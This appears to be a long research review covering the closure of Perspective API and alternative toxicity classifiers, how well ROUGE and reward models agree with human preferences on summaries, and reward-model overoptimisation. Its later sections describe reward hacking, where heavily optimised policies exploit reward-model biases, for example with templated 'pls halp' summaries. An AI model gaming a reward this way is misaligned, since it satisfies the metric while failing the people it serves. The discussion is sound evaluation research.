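*Bye Bye Perspective API* shows how widely researchers relied on the service. It found 241 papers that use or study Perspective through a systematic search, with some additions from citations. Of these, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data, while 18 examined Perspective itself. The true total is probably higher, since 57 of the papers selected for reading could not be obtained.

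The survey's main criticism is that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers, so users could not tell or report which version had produced their results. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotation instructions required only one of the two.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This does not affect continuations of 20 tokens, but Jain and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations averaged 524 characters in their multilingual test. If the limit applied at the time, Perspective did not score the end of many of them.

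The survey team also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. RealToxicityPrompts is among them, so it now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Each score includes the query time because the classifier has no version number and Jigsaw could have updated it during those three months.

From Perspective's failures, *Bye Bye Perspective API* derives ten requirements for a replacement:

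| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version, with a record of the model, dataset and metric |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid |
| Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
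| Multilinguality | Separate accuracy results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no company controls, kept separate from the systems it tests |
| Transparency | Public weights, training data and annotation instructions |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity developed with the communities affected |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and fixes |
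| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder |

The researchers have not built such a tool or estimated its cost, and they acknowledge that some of the requirements conflict with privacy, since context and annotator demographics are personal data. For detoxification studies, reproducibility, validity and independence matter most. A continuation generated from a web prompt has no real speaker, so the prompt is often its only context.

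### Possible replacements

Some researchers have kept using Perspective. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) used it in a replication of DExperts. About 4.2% of ordinary GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5, while all of DExperts' continuations scored below it.

That perfect result is not very precise, because it comes from only 200 continuations. The original DExperts figures imply a toxic rate of at least 0.5% per continuation, and at exactly that rate a sample of this size would contain no toxic text 37% of the time. Surana and colleagues also used a smaller base model, weaker steering, a penalty on repetition and one continuation per prompt. Their result is compatible with the original, but it is not comparable with a maximum over 25 continuations.

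Other recent papers have switched to open classifiers. *Detoxification for LLM*, for example, uses Detoxify, which researchers can download and keep. This largely solves the problem of silent updates, but Detoxify still reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity because its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. Its developers warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

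Detoxify would also be a poor choice for evaluating DExperts in particular. DExperts' expert and anti-expert were trained on comments from Jigsaw's Unintended Bias dataset, which was also used in one of the three competitions Detoxify draws on. DExperts could therefore score well partly because both were trained on the same labels. This is a milder form of the circularity in using one classifier as both reward and test.

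OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and easy to use, as Perspective was, and raises the same objections. OpenAI chooses its 13 categories and can change the underlying model without changing the name that users call. A study that adopts it could face another unexplained shift or another closure.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are safety classifiers with downloadable weights. A researcher defines unacceptable text in a written policy included in the prompt. This makes the definition explicit, but two studies using the same model may measure different things if their policies differ. Safety also differs from toxicity, since instructions for stealing a car are unsafe even when polite, and few safety policies prohibit insults such as "your essay is idiotic". Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with Llama Guard and concluded that toxicity and safety are related but distinct, so a study can't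 switch from one score to the other and treat the results as a continuous series.

General language models can also be used as judges, as Dong and colleagues did with Gemini 2.0 Flash. As with Perspective, the provider of a hosted judge can change or withdraw it, and the wording of the prompt is another source of variation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends disclosing the prompts and parameters of any language-model judge and, for new projects, using models with open weights and clear versions. Publishing the prompt doesn't preserve a hosted model, so the control set that Pozzobon and colleagues proposed for leaderboards would be useful here too.

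*Bye Bye Perspective API* concludes that no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. This seems right about validity, but it is somewhat harsh about the reproducibility of open models. A team that saves the exact weights, prompt and settings can repeat its measurement years later, which Perspective never allowed, although the measurement may be wrong in the same way each time.

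### What can still be checked

After the closure, researchers will be able to check published results only where the texts and scores have been kept. Cohere Labs' public archive of the 2023 rescoring, *black-box-api-challenges*, has folders for RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts, HELM and UDDIA. The RealToxicityPrompts entry on Stanford's AIMS website lists individual responses from 42 models on a later version of HELM.

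| Result | What survives | What researchers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts labels | Texts, with scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026 | Recalculate how the labels changed and test other classifiers on the same texts |
| DExperts, its baselines and HELM | Continuations and scores from the 2023 rescoring | Repeat the 2023 comparisons, rescore the texts or have people read them |
| UDDIA | Published and rescored results | Check the drop from 33.2% to 23.6%, and reread the texts if they are available |
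| Results with unpublished continuations | The figures in the paper | Check the arithmetic, but not the scores |

Quark's continuations are in neither the Cohere Labs archive nor the 2026 list of datasets. Unless someone rescores them before the deadline, nobody will be able to tell how much of Quark's lead over DExperts came from comparing toxicity scores computed at different times. If the texts survive elsewhere, a researcher could still score both systems with an open classifier, but that would answer a slightly different question.

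A new method can't be added to the old rankings, because its output will never have a Perspective score. A classifier trained on the archived scores could imitate Perspective, but a good imitation would reproduce its mistakes, including its low reliability on the few high-scoring texts that remain after strong detoxification. It is safer to rerun the older methods and score the prompts and every system's output with one fixed classifier. This takes more work than copying results from an earlier paper, but most of the older methods in these comparisons used versions of GPT-2, which is small enough to run with little compute.

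## How often summary metrics agree with people, pair by pair

Researchers can test a summary metric by asking people which of two summaries they prefer and counting how often the metric gives that summary the higher score. When Stiennon and colleagues did this, their reward model agreed with labellers about as often as labellers agreed with each other. ROUGE agreed with labellers slightly more often than chance on summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but no more often than chance on summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

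### Two summaries of one post

In each comparison, a labeller read a Reddit post and picked the better of two summaries. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which a metric scores the labeller's choice higher, so random guessing gives 50%. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same sampling temperature. Without this restriction, a metric could reach a high agreement rate just by giving higher scores to the stronger model's style.

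ROUGE compares each summary with the one the poster wrote. "Length" favours the longer summary, and "copying" favours the one that reuses more of the post's word pairs in their original order. Log probability favours the summary that a supervised model (one trained only on examples) is more likely to generate.

| Agreement with a labeller | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B human-feedback model |
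|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Copying | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Log probability (6.7B model) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |

The metrics' standard errors are between 0.6 and 2.2 points. The 60.4% for labellers in the last column is much less certain, with a standard error of 5.9 points.

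A reward model can agree with a labeller more often than another labeller does, because labellers make mistakes too. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability p. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68.6% implies that p is about 80%.

A perfect metric would therefore agree with a labeller on about 80% of the first set of pairs. On the same assumption, the 6.7B reward model ranks about 84% of those pairs correctly and ROUGE about 63%. The assumption is crude, since some pairs are harder than others, but it implies that the majority view of three labellers would match a fourth labeller's choice 74.4% of the time, which is the same as the measured rate for groups of at least three.

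ROUGE did no better on news, agreeing with labellers on 55.2% of pairs of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, while length alone agreed on 62.4%. The 6.7B reward model, trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

### Are the later pairs just closer?

ROUGE's agreement with people may have fallen from 57% to 50% only because the summaries were harder to rank. If a model consistently writes good summaries, any two of them will be similar in quality. The labellers also agreed with each other less often, and comparing their agreement with the metrics' agreement gives a rough test of this explanation.

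Between the two 6.7B models, the labellers' margin over chance halved, from 20.8 points to 10.4. If closer pairs were the whole explanation, each metric's margin should also have roughly halved.

| | Margin on supervised pairs | Expected margin on human-feedback pairs | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 19.7 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| Length | 6.9 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Copying | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
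| ROUGE | 6.9 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Log probability (6.7B model) | 4.3 | 2.2 | −2.7 |

The reward model, length and copying all came within about one standard error of the expected margin. ROUGE fell short by 3.6 points (1.7 standard errors) and log probability by 4.9 (2.2 standard errors).

For ROUGE this is suggestive but not conclusive, because the labellers' margin is so uncertain. If their true margin on the later pairs were 4.5 points instead of 10.4, ROUGE's expected margin would be only 1.5, and its shortfall could easily be chance. The reward model's margin is a more precise basis for comparison. It shrank to 62% of its earlier size, and a proportional drop would give ROUGE a margin of 4.3 points, about two standard errors above the actual figure. This comparison probably understates ROUGE's shortfall, because the policy had trained against the same reward model, which may have reduced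 that model's agreement with people for a separate reason. Closer pairs therefore explain much of ROUGE's decline, but probably not all of it.

ROUGE and log probability, the two metrics whose agreement with labellers fell furthest, both give higher scores to summaries that resemble the ones posters wrote. ROUGE measures the resemblance directly, and the log probabilities come from a supervised model trained to imitate those summaries. Resemblance is a useful sign of quality while a model writes worse summaries than the posters do, but labellers preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the posters' own, so a summary closer to the poster's was no longer likely to be better. Every extra token also lowers log probability, so it was higher for the shorter summary in about 70% of these pairs, whereas labellers leaned towards the longer one.

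### Altered summaries and the reward model's length bias

An agreement rate doesn't show what a reward model responds to. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues altered summaries in known ways and compared the scores before and after. In each row of the table, the first text is meant to be better.

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B reward model scored the better text higher | 6.7B reward model scored the better text higher |
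|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93% | 97% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in random order | 68% | 76% |
| Title of the post | Title printed twice | 85% | 58% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34% | 75% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 70% | 60% |

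The first result is the most impressive because reversed roles are the same kind of error as the false sentence about the unpaid rent, which scored 0.90 on ROUGE-1. Sentence order also has little effect on ROUGE, whereas both reward models usually scored the original order higher.

The fourth row shows a bias learned from the data. About two thirds of the dataset's posts are about relationships, and many ask for advice. The smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to summaries ending in a request for advice, even for posts from a forum where people only tell embarrassing stories. The larger model mostly avoided this bias but did worse on two other tests. It scored the doubled title higher in 42% of cases and three random sentences higher in 40%.

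Those two failures suggest a bias towards length, and a separate test with edited summaries measured it. Some labellers made small edits to improve a summary, and others, who did not know which version was the edited one, chose between the two. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7B reward model favoured it 89% of the time, the same rate as people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model favoured it only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people. (The paper's main text gives 63% for the reward model.)

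People also favoured improvements more often when they made the summary longer, by 12 points, but the reward model's gap was 23 points. About half of its apparent length bias matches a human tendency, which may be reasonable if adding a missing fact usually helps more than cutting a spare word. The rest of the bias is hard to see in the overall result, 84% for the reward model and 86% for people, because about three quarters of the edits made the summary longer.

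The reward model could also prefer the right version by only a small margin. In one published example, the labeller corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", which reverses the meaning. The correction raised the reward by 0.64, which corresponds to a prediction that only 65% of labellers would prefer the corrected version.

### How much of the human preference is length

Labellers tend to prefer longer summaries, and the human-feedback policies had learned to write close to the 48-token limit. Length could therefore partly explain their wins over the reference summaries. This includes the result for the 1.3B policy, which beat the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

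Stiennon and colleagues estimated this effect with logistic regression, which predicts the labeller's choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and how long the summaries are:

log odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + w · log(length of A / length of B).

Here s is a score for each system, and w is the weight of length. Both come from fitting the formula to the labellers' choices. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often A would win at the same length. For example, if w were 1 and one system's summaries were 25% longer than its opponent's, the length term would be 0.22, enough to raise a win rate from 65% to 70%.

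Correcting for length lowered the human-feedback policies' win rates against the references by about 5 points, but the 6.7B policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. These figures rule out length as the main reason for the policy's success.

The correction is only approximate because it uses one weight for every system. On news articles, where labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 1.28 points higher for the 1.3B human-feedback policy but only 0.14 points higher for the reference summaries. A longer summary can also include another important fact, so removing the effect of length removes some real improvement.

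A similar adjustment for length removes most of the lead-3 baseline's advantage over the reference summaries on news articles. Labellers gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the references 5.54, but lead-3 was about 50% longer. At the references' length, its estimated score falls to 5.68. The researchers also read 20 cases in which labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. A system can therefore get a high ROUGE score on this dataset by reproducing a poor summary.

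### Coverage and overall quality

The four rating axes help explain why length matters to people. The human-feedback policies beat the supervised models on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. Across models, average coverage closely tracked average overall quality. Coherence was high for every model, so it did little to distinguish them.

The pattern also holds in the individual ratings printed in the paper, which cover seven summaries of each of three Reddit posts. In all 21 cases, the overall grade is within one point of the coverage grade. Accuracy is a perfect 7 in 19 of them, including many poor summaries. For example, a post's title used as a summary scored 7 for accuracy and coherence, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. A reference summary scored 4 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 6 overall.

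That last case suggests that good coverage can outweigh a factual error. The researchers also include a comparison chosen to show this conflict. In the post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, but it also mentioned her problems with the bridal party. The other accurately said she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, but it left out most of the post. Labellers preferred the first summary by four to three. We can't tell from an overall preference whether the winning summary was more accurate or just more complete.

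### Later systems and other metrics

Later studies mostly report correlations instead of agreement rates. One such correlation, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that a metric and people rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Without ties, 57.7% agreement corresponds to a τ of about 0.15.

SummEval (Fabbri et al., 2021) is a common test set. It contains crowd and expert ratings of summaries that systems from 2017 to 2019 wrote of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. *References Matter* (2025) describes SummEval's main finding as low correlation between most metrics and human ratings of coherence, and weak or moderate correlation for relevance.

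Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, report a τ as high as 0.55 for ROUGE-L on the same data, equivalent to agreement on about 78% of pairs. This doesn't contradict Stiennon and colleagues' much lower figures, because SummEval compares very different systems, which makes many pairs easy to rank. Nguyen and colleagues also focus on evaluation without references, so their ROUGE scores appear to measure overlap with the source article, which would make them more like the copying measure than ordinary ROUGE. The high agreement did not carry over to other kinds of text. BLEU, another word-overlap metric, had a τ of −0.61 with accuracy ratings for summaries of scientific papers.

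Nguyen and colleagues note that people strongly preferred summaries by prompted large language models such as GPT-3 to those of older fine-tuned systems, even though the GPT-3 summaries had much lower ROUGE scores. Goyal, Li and Durrett reported this for news in 2022. ROUGE ranked whole systems in the wrong order, which is a more serious failure than missing small differences between similar summaries.

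Part of the problem is that a single reference shows only one person's way of summarising a text. *References Matter* scored each of SummEval's 11 human-written references per article against the others, and the average ROUGE-L score was only 28.5 out of 100. On a single article, ROUGE-1 scores for the human summaries differed by about 35 points on average, compared with less than 20 for the outputs of different models. The paper also ranked systems by ROUGE using one randomly chosen reference per article, and repeated this with new random choices. The resulting rankings had only weak to moderate correlations with each other, and some were negative. With a single reference, BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, gave rankings as stable as ROUGE did when it used the best match among 5 to 10 references.

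Adding references improved the metrics' correlations with human ratings for SummEval's older systems but not for newer models. In a test of four newer language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents, and no metric had more than a weak correlation with their ratings. However, the models' average ratings were all between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5, which left little variation for any metric to predict. The low correlations could therefore come from the problem of close pairs, a failure of the metrics, or both.

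For *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had twenty volunteers, including researchers and nurses, ask questions they needed answered for their own work and compare summaries of the ten most relevant paper abstracts. Across 420 comparisons, ROUGE-2 agreed with their choices at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.117, where 0 is chance. If the two answers were equally common, that would be about 56% agreement, close to ROUGE's result on supervised Reddit summaries. No other metric did much better, and the highest alpha was 0.173.

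The study is realistic but a poor test of ROUGE. It had no human-written reference summaries, so Cachola and colleagues used the titles of the ten papers instead. A low score means only that a summary did not resemble a list of titles. The study also has no human benchmark. Each reader judged answers to a personal question, and the researchers expected readers with different needs to disagree, so it isn't clear how high a metric could have scored.

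Human judges disagree about whether models now summarise better than people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which judges found language models and freelance writers broadly comparable at summarising news articles. Liu and colleagues' own results favour people. They had crowd workers rate human reference summaries alongside summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The source texts included long documents, science news and legal texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

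Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall preference can hide this trade-off and lead judges to favour fluent but less informative text. The first claim follows from the ratings, but the second does not fit their own data. The same workers also ranked the summaries by overall quality, and they placed the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The difference from earlier studies may come from the documents or the quality of the references rather than from judges being misled by fluency.

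### Emotion that summaries lose

Two 2026 papers by the same team report that RLHF can lead to summaries that cover the facts but lose the writer's anger or fear. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on TL;DR and CNN/Daily Mail and scored the summaries with a sentiment classifier. They reasoned that neutral summaries would all receive similar scores, so they used the variance of the scores as their main measure.

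| Training | β | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 35.8 | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 36.2 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 36.8 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 37.1 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 36.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.141 |

ROUGE-L rose slightly as the variance fell, so anyone relying on ROUGE would have seen only an improvement. Overall preference ratings might not reflect the change either. Stiennon and colleagues told labellers to consider whether a summary matched the style of the post, but listed style last among criteria ordered roughly from most to least important.

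The best evidence that readers would notice the difference comes from a small human test. Three annotators rated 50 pairs of summaries for emotional expression, and the average rating was 3.4 for the supervised model and 2.1 after RLHF. The annotators agreed reasonably well, with a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.62. This supports the claim that these particular policies wrote emotionally flatter summaries.

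Krasitskii and colleagues' explanation is much less convincing. They blame the KL penalty, but a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the supervised model. With a very large β the two models would be identical and the variance would be 0.210, yet in the table raising β moves the variance further from that value. The trend might reverse at larger values of β than those tested. Reporting each policy's measured KL divergence would have shown whether the penalty was working as intended.

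The paper also analyses the gradients and attributes 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the KL penalty. But its table splits the effect of each part of the training objective into positive and negative shares that add up to 1, so the 82% is the negative share of the KL term's own effect, not its share of all suppression. The team's other paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), compares the parts with one another and puts the KL penalty's share at 62%.

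The multilingual experiments are even weaker. They compare RLHF summaries in eight languages with the source texts, so they can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of shortening a text. The researchers also kept only sources that the classifier confidently rated as positive or negative. Some of those ratings will have been too extreme by chance, so even a faithful summary would tend to score closer to neutral than its source.

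The two papers also rank the eight languages in nearly opposite orders. After RLHF, English has the lowest variance in the first paper and the highest in the second, while Hungarian has the second-highest in the first and the lowest in the second. There is therefore little support for the claim that languages with complex word forms lose more emotion.

Human feedback doesn't always flatten emotion either. In the post about the first date at the beach, the writer is "really nervous and excited". The supervised model's summary left out his feelings, while the human-feedback model's described him as "a bit nervous and excited", which is milder than the original but closer to it than no emotion. One example can't settle the question. A better test would have people rate the emotion in each post and in supervised and human-feedback summaries of the same length.

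## What happens when a metric is optimised hard

Optimising a metric tests it more severely than checking how often it agrees with people on ordinary outputs. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text that the metric overrates. In summarisation, moderate optimisation of a reward model produced summaries that people preferred, but extreme optimisation made them much worse. Optimising ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner and at a lower level of quality.

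Suppose a metric ranks summaries exactly as people do, except that it gives its highest scores to the 1 in 1,000 summaries that have a flaw people hate. On random pairs, the metric would agree with people 99.8% of the time. But if a system wrote 1,000 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score, it would keep a flawed one 63% of the time.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising the metric lowers true quality. True quality can also improve, but by less than the metric indicates, which is a milder problem.

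### Training on ROUGE alone

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) gave an early warning in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a summariser to imitate the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower one. Another version combined this reward with continued imitation of the references.

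Five crowd workers then rated each system's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Imitation, then both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores was by far the least readable. Its summary of an article about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car failed before the Bahrain Grand Prix, scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the imitation-only summary. Yet it trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The reference summary contains "Lewis Hamilton has", so those three words count as matches even though the fragment tells the reader nothing. The summary also implies that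 Button finished ahead of a rival, although he never started the race.

Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward too. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

Continued imitation works much like a KL penalty, because it keeps the policy close to text that people wrote. With it, ROUGE-1 still rose by 1.6 points and the ratings rose slightly. The paper gives no error margins, so the small gain in ratings is uncertain, but a fall of 2.6 points in readability over 500 ratings is far too large to be chance. ROUGE-L was therefore harmful as the whole training signal but tolerable as one part of it. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests the same explanation for a loss of quality in one of its systems, where ROUGE-L had a large weight in the reward.

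### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings. They used existing crowd ratings of summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with one summary written by a person and four by different systems. They trained a small network on top of BERT, an older language model that they left unchanged, to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher. The network compares a summary with the article, so it needs no reference summary.

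On articles held out from training, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L. The researchers argue that a reward, unlike an evaluation metric, mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the mediocre ones, and that ranking the poor ones correctly matters less. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good, the crowd also rated 39% as good. For the learned reward the figure was 56%, which still leaves many errors that an optimiser could exploit.

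The team then trained one summariser twice, once with each reward. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Articles on which people rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The sample is tiny, but the difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Six of the ROUGE-trained summaries repeated sentences, compared with two of those trained with the learned reward. Neither version broke down as the ROUGE-trained model of Paulus and colleagues had, probably because the reward affected only which sentences the system picked from the article, not the separate component that rewrote them.

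In a second test, five people rated summaries that three systems had made of 30 articles by copying whole sentences. The average ratings were 2.52, 2.27 and 1.66, the reverse of the systems' order on ROUGE. This result is weaker evidence about the reward itself, because the systems also used different algorithms. Böhm and colleagues gave their system a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, which people tend to like anyway.

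### How far best-of-N moves the output

Best-of-N is a simple way to optimise a metric without training. The reference model generates N outputs, and the one with the highest metric score is kept. Only the ranking matters, so scoring by probability or by log odds gives the same result. A larger N means stronger optimisation, and a short derivation gives the KL divergence for a given N.

For a given output, let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. The output wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the output's original probability by N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning outputs:

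KL = log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u).

For a winner, u is the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1. The average logarithm of that largest number is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With N = 8, this gives 2.08 − 0.88, or about 1.2 nats. N = 64 gives 3.2 nats, N = 2,048 gives 6.6 and N = 60,000 gives 10. Always choosing from the top 1/N of outputs would give log N. The figure for best-of-N is almost 1 nat lower because the best of N draws often falls outside the top 1/N. The formula assumes no two outputs tie, and with ties the true divergence is smaller.

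Best-of-N sampling soon becomes impractical for moving further from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues' main 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 14 nats from its supervised starting point, and best-of-N would need about 3.3 million summaries per post to move that far.

### What labellers preferred as optimisation increased

Stiennon and colleagues optimised their metrics in both ways and asked labellers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. For PPO, they trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Small changes to the penalty had large effects, with a policy trained at β = 0.10 ending 3.8 nats from the supervised model and one trained at β = 0.05 ending 19 nats away.

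Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers' preference for the summaries fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the higher the predicted preference, the lower the actual preference tended to be.

The most extreme policy with published samples had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so this averages more than 5 nats per token, which means a typical token was well over 100 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. In one reference summary, the writer is 28, lives in San Jose and wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

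The other samples follow nearly the same template, whether the post is about a landlord who won't repair a fridge or a roommate who pockets rent. Somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", which is "negatively effecting" the writer's life, and the summary ends with abuse and "pls halp". The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, unlike the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got by optimising against a sentiment classifier with no penalty.

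The template also matches known weaknesses of the team's reward models. The models overrated longer summaries, and the smaller one usually scored a summary higher when a request for advice was added, even where none belonged. Such errors are a small bias on ordinary summaries, but here the policy had learned a template that exploited them on every post.

The team's main policies, at 14 and 18 nats, did not have this problem, and labellers preferred their summaries to the posters' own. One likely reason is that the final reward models were trained on more than 17,500 additional comparisons. In about 8,700 of these, both summaries came from a single policy that had been trained with PPO against the earlier version of the reward model, so people had labelled many of the kind of texts that optimisation produces. Other changes also improved the final models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the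 effect of the extra data.

For best-of-N, the team used up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. They selected summaries with ROUGE, the two final reward models and the earlier one. Labellers' preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

ROUGE did badly here even though it compared each candidate with the poster's summary, which the reward models were not given. This comparison also limits how well ROUGE can do, because a perfect search would return a copy of the poster's summary, which can only tie with the original.

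At the same average reward, labellers judged summaries from the two optimisation methods, best-of-N and PPO, to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model in KL divergence. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

### Fitted curves with a model as the judge

Measuring such curves precisely takes many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as true quality, calling it the "gold" reward, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.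 The prompts were general instructions rather than posts to summarise.

The gold score rose and then fell as d increased, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β in the next table come from fitting the curves, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The last two rows follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
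|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-N would peak at d = 2 (4 nats, or an N of about 150). By 16 nats, the outputs would be no better than the starting policy's.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at small distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

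Two kinds of error help explain the curves. In the simplest case, the proxy equals true quality plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Optimisation then raises quality half as much as it raises the proxy score, but quality never falls. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better among ordinary outputs, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding extra length in answers that are already far too long.

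Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. More training comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

More surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL, and worked only as a way of stopping early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also calculate that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model in k rounds should add β · d · log k to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same from round to round. That agrees with the experience of Stiennon and colleagues, although nobody tested the formula on their summaries.

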